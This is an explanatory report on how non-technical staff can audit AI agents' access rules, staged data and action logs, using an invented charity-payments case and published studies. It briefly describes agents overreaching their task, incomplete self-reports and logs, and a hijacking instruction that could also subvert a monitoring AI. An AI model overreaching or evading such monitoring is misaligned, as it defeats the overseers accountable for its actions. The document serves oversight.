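# Making AI Access Permissions and Agent Actions Auditable by Non-Technical Staff

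## What an agent is allowed to do, what it is given and what it does

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read data and take actions. Besides answering questions with text, as a chatbot does, an agent with the right connections can open files, look up records, draft payments and send emails. Organisations give agents this access for ordinary office work, and the person accountable for what the agents do with it is often a finance manager, records officer, head of department or auditor who has never written code. Checking an agent means finding out what it is allowed to do, what data it has been given, what changes are pending and what it has already done.

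Definitions of an agent vary a little. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents by their parts, as a language model plus ordinary software that runs external tools for it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines them by their behaviour, as systems that make decisions and act towards complex goals with limited human supervision. The definition by parts is more useful to someone who has to check an agent, because the most dependable controls and records are in the ordinary software around the model.

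### How an agent uses a tool

The language model inside an agent only produces output, so it cannot open a folder or move money by itself. When a task requires such an action, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result. The model reads the result and then writes another call or a final answer, so one task may involve a long chain of calls that the person who assigned it never sees.

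The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for these exchanges that lets one agent work with tools from many suppliers. The AI company Anthropic introduced it as open source in November 2024. MCP's introduction for newcomers compares it to a USB-C port, one shape of socket for many devices. The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. According to the July announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. That is a loose measure of use, since one project may download the same kit many times.

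The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates the exchange with a weather service:

1. The AI application sends the service's server a request for its list of tools. The server returns one tool, with the name `get_weather`, a one-line description, and a note that the tool needs a city name or zip code.
2. The application puts this list in front of the model, together with whatever the user has typed. The model selects a tool.
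3. The model writes a call: `get_weather`, location "New York". The application sends it to the server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns a line of text, 72°F and partly cloudy, which the application passes back to the model.

Put a bank in place of the weather service and the exchange keeps its shape. The call then carries a payee and an amount.

After the model writes a call and before the server runs it, the software holds a complete request that has not yet had any effect. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that a separate program can intercept the request at this stage and apply permission rules before forwarding it. Such a program can also record each call as it passes, so the record does not rely on the agent's own account.

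Tool names are less helpful to non-technical staff. Programmers choose them, and the specification advises against using spaces. Its examples of valid names include `DATA_EXPORT_v2` and `admin.tools.list`, and a readable title is optional. Yan argues that people without software backgrounds have to judge whether an action spends money, publishes or deletes something, or opens private data, and that technical names do not show this. No central authority checks that a tool's name and description fully cover its effects. The list of tools can also change after someone has approved the connection. The NSA warns that a server that an organisation already trusts can often gain new abilities or reach new data without new approval.

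The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Its overview page goes further, stating that applications must obtain the user's consent before running any tool and that users should understand what each tool does. The same page states that the protocol cannot enforce any of this. Whether a finance manager sees anything before a payment goes out therefore depends on which product the organisation bought and how it was set up.

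### An invented example: the charity's invoices

In this invented example, a small charity uses an agent to process about forty supplier invoices a month. The agent reads the invoices that arrive in a shared folder. It also reads the supplier register, which holds each supplier's name, email address and bank account. It prepares payments and register corrections, but neither takes effect until the finance manager releases it. When an invoice needs clarification, the agent emails the supplier, and those emails go out at once.

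An invoice for £2,400 arrives from Northgate Catering, a regular supplier, with a bank account that does not match the one in the register. The agent emails Northgate to confirm the change and receives a reply within the hour. It then prepares a £2,400 payment to the new account and a correction that would add that account to the register. In its final message, the agent tells the finance manager that it has processed the invoice, confirmed the bank details with the supplier and prepared the payment for release.

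Whether the manager should release the payment depends on which address the agent wrote to, and the message doesn't include it. If the agent took the address from the register, the reply is some evidence that the change is real, but if it took the address from the invoice, anyone who forged the invoice could also have confirmed the change. The manager can judge this without a programmer, but only if they can find the address.

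### Access rules, staged data and action records

The manager has three things to read: what an agent is allowed to do, what it is given and what it does. Booth and colleagues divide the problem in much the same way in their plan for a NIST project on agents, which lists granting access rights, tracking data sources and logging actions as separate areas of work. Their paper is a call for comments, so it uses the division to organise the problem and reports no findings about what works.

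An access rule states who or what may take which action on which data, under which conditions. An example is "The agent may prepare payments but may not release them." Some rules set in advance whether a kind of action is allowed, must wait for a person's answer, or is never allowed. Others are built into the accounts and credentials the agent uses. For example, under MCP, a server may show an agent only the tools that its credentials permit. The manager needs to know the agent's effective access, which is what it can reach once all the rules, groups and exceptions combine. This can be far more than the job requires. The NSA describes a connection to GitHub, a service where programmers store code, in which the user granted blanket access and the tools could then read private collections and write to public ones. A user who wanted help with one project may have handed over all of them. Narrower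 rules are hard to write because an agent works out its steps as it goes. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

Staged data covers both the data that someone has put in front of the agent and the changes that the agent has prepared. The invoices in the shared folder and the supplier register are staged input, meaning data selected or copied to a place where the agent may read it. Errors in this input carry through into the agent's work. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a pricing agent whose data source still holds yesterday's price of $49.99 after the company has raised it to $59.99. The agent quotes the old price, the customer buys, and the company loses $10 a unit, although the agent performed every step correctly.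 A copy that fails to refresh is enough to cause this kind of error.

The £2,400 payment and the correction to the register are staged changes, which the agent has prepared but which have not yet taken effect. Software can create this pause in several ways. In the current version of MCP, for example, a server can respond to a call with a request for confirmation, and the application then repeats the call with the person's answer attached. In the July announcement, the head of product at the database company Supabase gives a query that would delete data as one use for this. It makes sense to treat input and prepared changes under one name, because a person can check both in time to prevent a problem. The charity's emails go out without such a pause, so the supplier already has an email by the time the manager hears of it.

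Action records show what an agent has already done. The most dependable is the action log, the record of tool calls written by the software around the agent. The agent's final message is a self-report, its own account of what it did. In the Northgate case, the self-report mentions a confirmation, and a good log should hold the address. But according to the NSA, many MCP implementations keep no log or record only minimal technical details. A log may also fail to separate the agent's actions from those of the staff whose accounts it uses. A Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the security company Aembit found that more than two-thirds of organisations cannot clearly tell the two apart, as reported in ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*.

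A reviewer who knows both the rules and the task can check the log for overreach, meaning any action or data access that the assigned task did not require. An agent can overreach without breaking a rule. If the charity's agent has permission to read the whole finance drive and opens the payroll folder while checking a caterer's invoice, it has broken no access rule, but the manager still has reason to object.

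### Why the checking falls to non-technical staff

Non-technical staff are people who answer for the work or the data but have no engineering training. The reason to give them the task is that they know what the work is for and what harm a mistake would do. An engineer can confirm that a payment call ran without error, but it takes somebody who knows what Northgate delivered to judge whether the charity owes it £2,400. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran describe data analysts using the same kind of knowledge when they question an oddly round total, a transaction dated on a bank holiday or a price lower than they would expect. Their main recommendation is to build such checks into the data systems, which helps with errors that somebody has foreseen but helps less with unforeseen ones, such as a caterer's invoice for an event that the charity cancelled.

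In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, and the head of security for limiting what the agent can reach and for how quickly someone can stop it. Nandakumara adds that financial regulators in Britain and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. A department head who is accountable for an agent needs to see enough of the record to defend approving it or to refuse approval.

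People who know the work may still not check it carefully. Michael and Roesner note, from earlier research on permissions, that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. A finance manager with forty payments to release on a Friday afternoon could plausibly do the same.

Organisations are handing more decisions to AI. In an Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported by Zorz in October 2026, 70% of organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that the survey covered ten markets, and that 24% of respondents said AI had reached data it should not have and the same share reported an unauthorised action. The figures are self-reported, and Illumio has a commercial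 interest in them because it sells products that restrict what systems can connect to. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a later survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI can act on its own.

In the Illumio survey, 84% of respondents claimed general visibility into how AI systems reach data and other systems, but only 49% said they could audit every action. At least 35% therefore claimed visibility but not the ability to audit every action. Both answers can be true, since a person can have a fair overview without the detail, but the charity's manager needs the detail about one email address. The respondents also had the training and tools of people who run IT and security for a living, so it would be surprising if the share of finance managers and records officers who could audit every action were higher than 49%.

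## What makes a record auditable by someone without engineering training

More organisations in the Illumio survey claimed visibility into their AI systems than claimed they could audit every action, but interpreting that gap requires a definition of "audit". A record is auditable for a reader who can use it to establish what an agent may do or has done, check the answer against evidence, and act on the finding.

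Whether a record is auditable depends on who reads it. The same file can be auditable for the engineer who set up an agent and useless to the finance manager who answers for its payments. *AS 1215*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, requires audit files to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand the work. Similarly, the international standard for plain language, as described in the Government of Canada's *The ISO plain language standard*, considers writing plain if its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it.

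### Visible, explained and observable records

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, which means that someone can open the data, from explainability, which means making a system's workings understandable to people, and auditability, which is the capacity for independent evaluation against standards set in advance. Engineers also use the term observability for the ability to monitor a system as it runs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that observability is not enough. A dashboard may record prompts and tool names but leave out who approved an action or what kind of data it involved, so an operator can tell that something happened but not whether it complied with policy.

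In the Northgate case, the log is visible if the finance manager has permission to open the file. The agent explains the payment in its final message by saying that the supplier confirmed the new account. The IT contractor's dashboard makes the agent observable and shows that every call that day finished without an error. The manager could have all of this and still not know which address the agent wrote to. The record is auditable for the manager when they can find that address, compare it with the one in the supplier register, and hold the £2,400 if the two differ.

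### Legibility and the Singapore Consensus

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published in December 2023, includes a section on the "legibility of agent activity". It argues that the more users know about an agent's actions and reasoning, the more easily they can notice problems and intervene. The paper suggests giving users a ledger of the agent's actions, which slows the work down less than asking for approval each time. It also warns that a model's written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its decision, so a user who relies on that reasoning may have a false sense of security.

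A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and build audit interfaces that let end users inspect what the agent did on their behalf.

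The Consensus calls an agent's actions auditable if someone can reconstruct them, and treats whether people can understand them as a separate principle, legibility. This division is sensible for engineering work, but a log that allows perfect reconstruction is no help to a records officer who cannot follow it, so the definition used here requires both. The companion report collects recommendations from developers and governments but does not test whether such an interface helps end users make better decisions.

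### Four properties of the record

An auditable record is readable, faithful and complete, and someone other than the party it describes has written at least part of it.

A record is readable if its intended readers can find, understand and use what they need. A log entry can include every field of a payment and still be unclear to a manager if the payee appears as a twenty-character code and the tool is named `pmt_exec_v2`. Nian and colleagues do not list readability as a separate requirement because they think that recording enough fields to reconstruct each action largely covers it, as it probably does for engineers.

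Every entry in a faithful record correctly describes something that happened. If the log lists an email to Northgate's registered address, the agent sent an email to that address.

A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period, with the details needed to answer the reader's question. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) identifies a gap of this kind in a draft internet standard on agent identity. The draft requires an audit log to include at least seven fields, one of which is the action the agent requested, but it does not require details such as an email's recipient. The charity could buy a product that meets this minimum and still have no recipient addresses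 to check.

The need for another writer is the least obvious of the four, and current agents do badly on it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) audited sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, the only writer of the record was the software that runs the agent's tool calls. The paper compares such a record to hearsay in court, where a party's account of its own conduct does not prove what the party did. An action log is still better evidence than the agent's final message, because the model does not compose it. But the same software carries out the calls and writes the log, so a fault in it can affect both. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed the log since the software signed it, but not that the log was true or complete at that point.

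Zhao proves that careful reading cannot make up for a missing second writer. Applied to the charity, the proof runs roughly as follows. In two possible versions of March, the agent's log lists the same twelve emails, all to addresses in the supplier register. The log is complete in the first version, but in the second the agent also sent a thirteenth email, to an unknown address, that the log omits. Because the manager sees the same log either way, any method of reading it must lead to the same verdict. A verdict that every email went to a registered address would be wrong in the second version, and a verdict that some email did not would be wrong in the first. The manager can therefore safely conclude only that the log is not enough to answer the question.

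The mail provider's list of sent messages would show whether the agent emailed only registered addresses, if the list is accurate and the agent has no other way to send email. A single authenticated email to an unregistered address is enough to disprove that claim, while supporting it takes much more evidence. Most offices already hold some records from a source other than the agent's log, such as bank statements and mail logs, though staff may never have compared them with that log.

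### Four tests of the reader

The only way to tell whether a record is readable is to give it to the intended reader and ask them questions that have known answers. Four kinds of question cover most of what an accountable person needs to know. The examples assume the charity has no rule about whom the agent may email.

| What the reader should be able to do | A question for the charity's manager | A correct answer |
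|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the rules would allow a request | Could the agent email an address that is not in the register? | Yes. No rule limits whom it may email. |
| Say what changed and for whom | What has happened so far with Northgate's invoice? | The agent has emailed one address and prepared a payment and a register correction. No money has moved. |
| Notice a planted error | Is anything wrong in this list of forty payments, one of which has a digit changed? | The manager picks out the changed payment and no others. |
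| Know what to do next | The agent took the address from the invoice. What now? | Hold the payment and ask Northgate at the address in the register. |

Researchers have begun to score readers in similar ways. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a new display for agents' work by asking 14 or 15 questions about each run, on topics such as the agent's overall activity and the files it produced. Eight participants answered 93% correctly with the new display and 80% with an existing dashboard. The group was small and the runs were AI research tasks, so the percentages probably don't carry over to a finance office, but the method could. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) instead asked participants to explain aloud what the agent did and why. The researchers then counted mentions of details such as steps, formulas, particular cells and the agent's mistakes. An open explanation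 can reveal misunderstandings that a quiz would miss, but counting mentions may give higher scores to people who talk more, whether or not they are right.

The planted-error test must include some clean records, as the experiments of Dai and colleagues did, because otherwise a reader who objects to everything would get a perfect score. For all four tests, the answer key must come from what the agent actually did, not from the record being tested.

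Sometimes the right answer is that the record does not settle the claim. Zhao allows three verdicts (supported, contradicted and undecidable) and asks the auditor to name the missing record for an undecidable claim. The test is whether a manager knows what to do next, and feeling sure that all is well is not enough to pass it. A manager who replies, "I can't release this until I know which address it wrote to," has passed.

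### Three hard cases

Suppose the charity's log accurately records all 3,000 tool calls that the agent made in March, and the mail provider's records agree with it, but the entries are in a machine format and the manager cannot find Northgate among them. By the definition above, this log is auditable for an engineer but not for the manager. The manager can ask an engineer to translate, much as financial auditors rely on specialists, but then needs some way to check the translation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes different views for different roles, all connected to the same source record. Linking each plain-language sentence to its log entry would provide that connection. Shi and DiFranzo also note that giving everyone the full log may expose sensitive data.

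A clear summary that omits the one harmful step is more dangerous than a confusing one, because a confused manager might at least check the log. The sentence "The agent processed forty invoices, queried three suppliers and prepared forty payments" could be true even if the agent had also emailed the whole supplier register, including bank details, to a stranger. The manager would understand the sentence in seconds and could answer any question about its contents, but would not learn about the email. The log may have gaps too. Dai and colleagues found that a widely used coding agent's records omitted some tool calls, although they contained nothing false.

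A true statement can also mislead when two readers take its key word differently. In Zhao's invented teaching example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its agent emails an attachment to an outside press address after a user clicks to confirm in the chat window. Formal permissions come from a separate authorization server, and its log has none for that email. The firm's statement is true of this email if "approves" means that somebody clicked, but false if it means that somebody granted a permission covering this recipient and this attachment. An office manager could easily assume the first meaning and the security team the second, and neither would notice the disagreement.

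Zhao proposes settling what a claim means before anyone opens the records. An auditable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The firm's sentence becomes a claim that every time the agent emailed an attachment to an outside address in March, it complied with version 3 of a particular policy. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. The press email contradicts this claim if the server's log is complete.

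The new version covers less than the old one, since it leaves out emails without attachments, and it is harder for a lay reader to understand. Keeping the plain sentence and defining the key word beside it may work better: "Approved means that a named person agreed to this recipient and this attachment before the email went out." Likewise, "confirmed with the supplier" in the Northgate message should include the address and where the agent found it. Even a precise record cannot show what the person understood when they agreed.

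### The argument for legibility

The case for giving non-technical staff records they can read rests on four premises:

1. The staff who know what the work is for can best judge an agent's action.
2. They can judge only what they can read.
3. Reading a faithful record lets them find errors.
4. When they find an error, someone corrects it.

If all four conditions hold, readable records lead to fewer uncorrected errors. The benefit shrinks when any of them holds only some of the time. For example, if staff can read half the records, notice half the errors in those, and get half of the errors they notice corrected, they get one error in eight corrected, assuming errors are spread evenly across the records.

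People who know what the work is for often have a stake in it. A department head who chose the agent and promised savings from it has a motive to find its actions acceptable. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not see internal audits of AI as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. This is a good reason to add a judge with no stake in the work, but it doesn't show that an outsider would know better than the charity's manager whether Northgate catered the event.

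People can also judge some of an agent's actions without reading a log. The manager may discover a wrong payment from the bank statement or a supplier's complaint. Software can do some of the reading as well. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that users may lack the time to go through logs and suggested using a second AI system to monitor the first. Both approaches leave gaps. A bank statement arrives after the money has gone, and it would not show that the agent had opened the payroll folder. OpenAI noted that a malicious instruction that hijacks an agent could hijack its monitor too. Someone also has to understand any alert the monitor raises.

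The premise that people who read a record will find the errors is the easiest to test by experiment and the most doubtful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) warns of an "illusion of accountability", in which a full list of steps overwhelms readers, a summary hides the mistake, and readers can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Even a faithful record may contribute to this, because the manager may take a sensible sequence of steps as evidence that the result is right.

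The person reading a record may also find an error too late, or have no power to correct it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, for features that make correction possible. They found clear evidence of records for monitoring the agent in 37 documents, of a way to recover from a wrong action in 2, and of a way for a user or another affected person to challenge an action in 1. These counts cover only what the documents disclose, so some of the systems may have undisclosed recovery features. OpenAI advised that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval first. The charity does the opposite with its emails, which go out without approval and which the manager cannot recall after reading about them.

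## Reading access rules: what the rules say and what they allow

A manager can check access rules first, because they exist before the agent acts. Most systems store them as a list of rules that each allow or deny something. A manager can understand every rule on the list and still be wrong about the agent's effective access, which depends on how the rules, groups and exceptions combine.

### From a list of rules to effective access

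When rules disagree, the system needs a way to combine them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes the usual method, which Amazon's cloud service uses. The system refuses a request unless at least one rule allows it. If any rule denies the request, the system refuses it, no matter how many others allow it.

Suppose the charity's Finance folder contains three smaller folders, for invoices, the supplier register and payroll, and that two rules apply:

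1. The invoice agent may read the Finance folder and everything in it.
2. Members of the Finance Assistants group may not read the Payroll folder.

The first rule allows the agent to read the March salaries because Payroll is inside Finance, and no rule denies the request. The second rule does not apply because the IT contractor gave the agent its own account and never added that account to the group. The finance manager thinks of the agent as doing a finance assistant's job, and so wrongly concludes from the second rule that Payroll is closed to it.

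Both rules are clear, and simpler English would not have helped. The manager needed to know who belongs to the group, which the list does not show. CERIAS's *Expandable Grids*, a page from a security research centre at Purdue University, gives a similar example from Windows XP. The permissions window for a user named Wesley lists read permission for a file but not write permission, yet he can write to it because he belongs to a group that can. CERIAS reports that many people in its user studies misread this case.

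Adding the agent to Finance Assistants would block its access to Payroll, but would also give it the group's other permissions. A safer fix would be to replace the first rule with one that lists only the invoices and the supplier register.

Even someone who has the full list of rules and every group's membership needs to know how the system combines rules, because methods differ. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) lists several. A denial may always take precedence, as in Amazon's method, or the system may follow the more specific rule, the newest rule, or the first rule on the list. Suppose the agent does join Finance Assistants, and another rule allows the invoice agent, by name, to read Payroll. The agent can't read Payroll if the group's denial takes precedence, but it can if the system follows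 the more specific rule, because a rule about one account is more specific than a rule about a group. Windows follows the denial when two rules differ only in whom they cover, and the more specific rule when they differ in which files they cover.

A mistake about effective access can expose a lot of data. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft researchers shared a dataset through a download link. The link's access token gave full control of an internal storage account and exposed 38 terabytes of data.

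Such mistakes are harder to notice when some people decide who should have access and others write the rules. Beckerle and Martucci (2013), in *Formal Definitions for Usable Access Control Rule Sets*, summarise earlier research on organisations that divide the work this way. The people who decide often do not see the rules, and those who write the rules do not know the intentions behind them. The charity's manager and its IT contractor are in this position.

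### A grid of who can do what

One remedy is software that calculates and displays effective access. *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) describes such a display, built for Windows XP. It is a grid with users and groups along the top and files and folders down the side. Each cell contains four squares, for reading, writing, running and deleting. Green means that the user can take the action, red means that they cannot, and yellow means that the answer varies further down, for example because the action is allowed on some files in a folder but not others. On the charity's grid, the invoice agent would have a green square for reading the Payroll folder, so the manager could see the problem without having heard of the Finance Assistants group.

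The researchers compared the grid with the standard Windows list in a study of 36 people. *Visualization*, a set of course slides (Endert, 2009), describes them as engineering undergraduates. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) gives the accuracy for nine kinds of task, including viewing permissions, changing them and comparing groups, each at a small and a large size. Accuracy was higher with the grid in thirteen of these eighteen comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. In the comparison with the widest gap, everyone completed the task correctly with the grid, compared with 6% with the Windows list.

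These figures probably overstate the effect of the display alone, because the researchers had also changed the combination method so that the newest rule won. Bauer explains that they ran another study to find out which change had helped. In that 2009 study, Reeder and colleagues recruited 54 science and engineering students who used computers daily but had never administered a system. The students managed permissions on a simulated file server with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. One third used the Windows list, one third used the grid with the Windows combination method, and one third used the grid with a method in which the more specific rule wins where possible.

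On six tasks involving conflicting rules, accuracy was 33.3% with the Windows list, 41.7% with the grid, and 70.4% with the grid and the new combination method. The grid therefore added about 8 percentage points, and the method added nearly 29. The later published version, *More than skin deep* (2011), reports that the method made a statistically significant difference in five of the six tasks.

One of these tasks helps explain the result. Students had to give a teaching assistant, Jana, access to a file that one of her groups was allowed to open and another was denied. Under the Windows method, clicking on Jana's red squares left them red because the group's denial overrode any permission in her own name. Students had to change the group's rule or remove her from the group, and 11% managed this with the grid, compared with 44% with the Windows list. When the more specific rule took precedence,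 a click turned the squares green and 89% succeeded.

However, the new method did worse than the Windows method on another task. A teaching assistant named Kent had become an ordinary student, and his access to the gradebook was supposed to end. Students as a group had no access, but Kent still had permissions in his own name. Under the new method, these still applied after his role changed, and only 50% of participants completed the task correctly, compared with 88% of those who used the grid with the Windows method. An agent could keep access in the same way if someone gave it an individual permission for a one-off job and later relied on a group rule to restrict it.

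In Jana's case, the students mostly had trouble changing the rules, which the charity's manager can leave to the contractor. The grid may therefore be more useful than the 8-point gain suggests for someone who only has to notice that a square is the wrong colour. But coloured squares don't express conditions very well. For example, under the rule "The agent may prepare payments under £500 to suppliers in the register", whether a square should be green or red depends on the amount and the payee.

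### Rules in controlled English

Sentences can express conditions, and some systems accept rules written as sentences. PERMIS, an access control system for shared research computing, has an editor that uses a controlled natural language, a small part of English with fixed sentence patterns that a program can interpret. *Expressions of Expertness* (Inglesant, Sasse and colleagues, 2008) gives examples such as "Staff can print on HP Laserjet 1." The editor converts the sentences into the code that the system enforces, then generates English text from that code. The person writing the rules can compare this text with what they meant. Because the text comes from the enforced code, it describes the rules actually in force, including any mistakes the writer made.

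PERMIS also refuses anything that no rule allows, so an author seldom needs to write a denial. Written this way, the charity's policy might be two sentences: "The invoice agent can read from Invoices" and "The invoice agent can read from Supplier Register." The agent cannot read Payroll because neither sentence mentions it, and the manager does not have to work out how a permission and a denial interact. Beckerle and Martucci interviewed seven IT support professionals, who named conflicting rules as the most annoying problem in maintaining a rule set. Their criteria for an understandable set include no conflicts, no redundant rules and as few rules as possible.

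Inglesant and colleagues tested the editor on 17 people who were skilled with computers but were not security specialists, including researchers, library web administrators and project managers. Each person wrote a policy for a short scenario in which clerks, analysts and owners needed different access to a database. Fifteen produced an accurate, working policy within 45 minutes and ten attempts. Those fifteen took about 27 minutes and five attempts on average, which is slow for a policy with three roles and three resources.

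Some mistakes were grammatical. The program rejected "Owners can read Name" and required "Owners can read from Name." It also rejected any item that had not already been defined, which was a nuisance but meant that a misspelt "databsae" caused an error message instead of a useless rule. Other mistakes were about meaning. Many participants confused giving a person a role with deciding what that role may do. Several tried to treat the whole database as a single item, which, according to the paper, can give away more access than the person writing the rule intends. The charity's rule about the Finance folder and everything in it has the same fault.

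The study's participants wrote policies, and it did not measure whether a manager who only reads the generated English could predict what the system would allow. Reading a restricted grammar is probably easier than writing in it, but a reader still has to know who holds each role. For example, a manager cannot tell whether "Clerks can read from Payroll" applies to an agent without knowing whether the agent is a clerk.

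### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can explain almost any policy in ordinary English, with no special editor and no fixed grammar. Vatsa and colleagues tested how well such explanations reflect an understanding of the policy. They used 587 policies for Amazon's cloud service, which earlier researchers had produced by collecting 41 policies from user forums and altering them. For each policy, the experiment went as follows:

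1. The model wrote an explanation of the policy.
2. In a fresh session, the model wrote a new policy from that explanation alone.
3. The model explained the new policy.
4. Software checked whether the old and new policies allowed exactly the same requests.
5. A separate program scored how similar the two explanations were in meaning.
6. The model read the original policy and predicted whether it would allow or deny each of 20 requests, half of which it allowed.

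Among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the two explanations were 90.7% to 96.0% similar. The same models predicted only 59.1% to 67.9% of the individual decisions correctly, on a test where answering "allow" every time would have scored 50%. Between 36.0% and 93.7% of policies had the same effect after the round trip, depending on the model. For models without this kind of reasoning, the range was much lower, at 15.4% to 45.8%.

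Predicting decisions is the measure closest to what the manager needs, which is to know whether the agent can open the March salaries. The similarity score is a poor substitute, because two explanations can agree and both be wrong about Payroll. The best model, Grok 3, rewrote 93.7% of the policies correctly but got about a third of the individual decisions wrong. Vatsa and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a policy by matching patterns it has seen before, without tracking what the policy permits in each case.

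Grok 3 came out in early 2025, and current models would probably predict more decisions correctly. But the manager could not use a higher average accuracy to identify the wrong explanations, which may be just as fluent as the correct ones.

A small error in wording can greatly change what a rule allows. In one of the paper's examples, a model that is supposed to give developers access to the folder `project-data` writes a rule that covers everything whose name begins with `project-`. In another, a request about storage for logs and backups becomes a rule that covers any storage area with "log" or "backup" in its name. At the charity, a rule for "invoice folders" could also cover a folder named "Invoice disputes, legal advice".

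### Checking a simplified description against the policy

PolicySummarizer, the tool that Vatsa and colleagues built in response, uses exact methods to work out what a policy allows and a language model only to shorten the result. Their example is a musician who wants the public to be able to download songs from one folder and lyrics from another. The policy allows access to everything, and then denies access to everything except those two kinds of file. The tool handles it in six steps:

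1. It translates the policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. From the formula it builds a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that reads a request one character at a time and accepts it only if the policy allows it.
3. It converts the part of the automaton that concerns file names into a regular expression, which is a pattern that programmers use to describe a set of texts. The pattern is exact but hard to read. The musician's has over 4,000 characters.
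4. A language model rewrites the pattern in a shorter form.
5. The tool counts the file names that both patterns match and divides this by the number that at least one of them matches. Two patterns that match the same names score 1.
6. If the score reaches a threshold that the user has set, the tool shows the short pattern. Otherwise it shows the long one.

If the exact pattern matches 100 file names, for example, and the short one matches those and 25 others, the score is 100 divided by 125, or 0.8. The musician's short pattern scored 1. Of the short patterns for 546 Amazon policies, 497 matched the original exactly and 27 had little or no overlap with it. The comparison in step 5 stops a user from relying on one of those 27.

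A score just below 1 can still hide a serious mistake, because every file name counts equally. If the exact pattern matched 9,999 names and the short one matched those plus the March salaries, the score would be 0.9999. Vatsa and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold of 1 where the stakes are high. The tool also has to limit which names it counts, and for Amazon's policies it counted only those of up to 100 characters. Finally, it checks the description only against the policy, so it can produce an accurate description of a policy that is itself wrong.

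To test whether the descriptions help people, the researchers recruited 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers. Participants rated their experience with Amazon's access rules at about 3 out of 5 on average. Each participant answered questions about policies using the raw code, then answered the same questions with the tool.

| Question | Correct with raw code | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
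|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows access to | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| Give an example of access outside the reports area | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Which files became accessible after a change? | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| Which files stopped being accessible? | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The improvement on the second question was not statistically significant. The last two questions concerned a pair of policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests, so the correct answer to both was "none". With the raw code, more than half the participants reported changes that had not happened.

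All participants used the raw code first, so some may have done better the second time because they had already seen the policies. Vatsa and colleagues estimated this effect from the second question, where wrong answers fell from 12 to 6. If practice alone had halved the errors on the other questions, about 8 to 10 fewer people would have answered them correctly than actually did. The estimate assumes that practice helps equally on every question, which the study did not test, but practice alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

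Average confidence on the last two questions rose from 2.81 to 4.00 out of 5, and accuracy rose too. But the study did not include a misleading summary, so it could not show whether people would have been equally confident in a wrong one.

The charity's manager could not use the tool as it stands, because its output is still code. For the musician's policy, it produces `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, where `.*` stands for any text and `|` means "or". For an engineer, that is a great improvement on 4,000 characters. The tested version also describes only which files are accessible, not who can reach them or what actions are allowed, although Vatsa and colleagues say the method could cover these too. If someone asks a language model to turn the pattern into a sentence, nothing checks the result, so the errors from the round-trip experiment could return.

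### Summaries drawn from access logs

*Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) presents LANTERN, a system that describes access rules in ordinary prose for managers, department chairs and deans. It is designed for organisations whose written policies are out of date. A language model first writes a small program to read the organisation's logs of who opened what, whatever their format. A conventional algorithm then looks for rules that would account for the entries, based on attributes such as department, job title and how sensitive a file is. Finally, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, turns the rules into a report for business readers.

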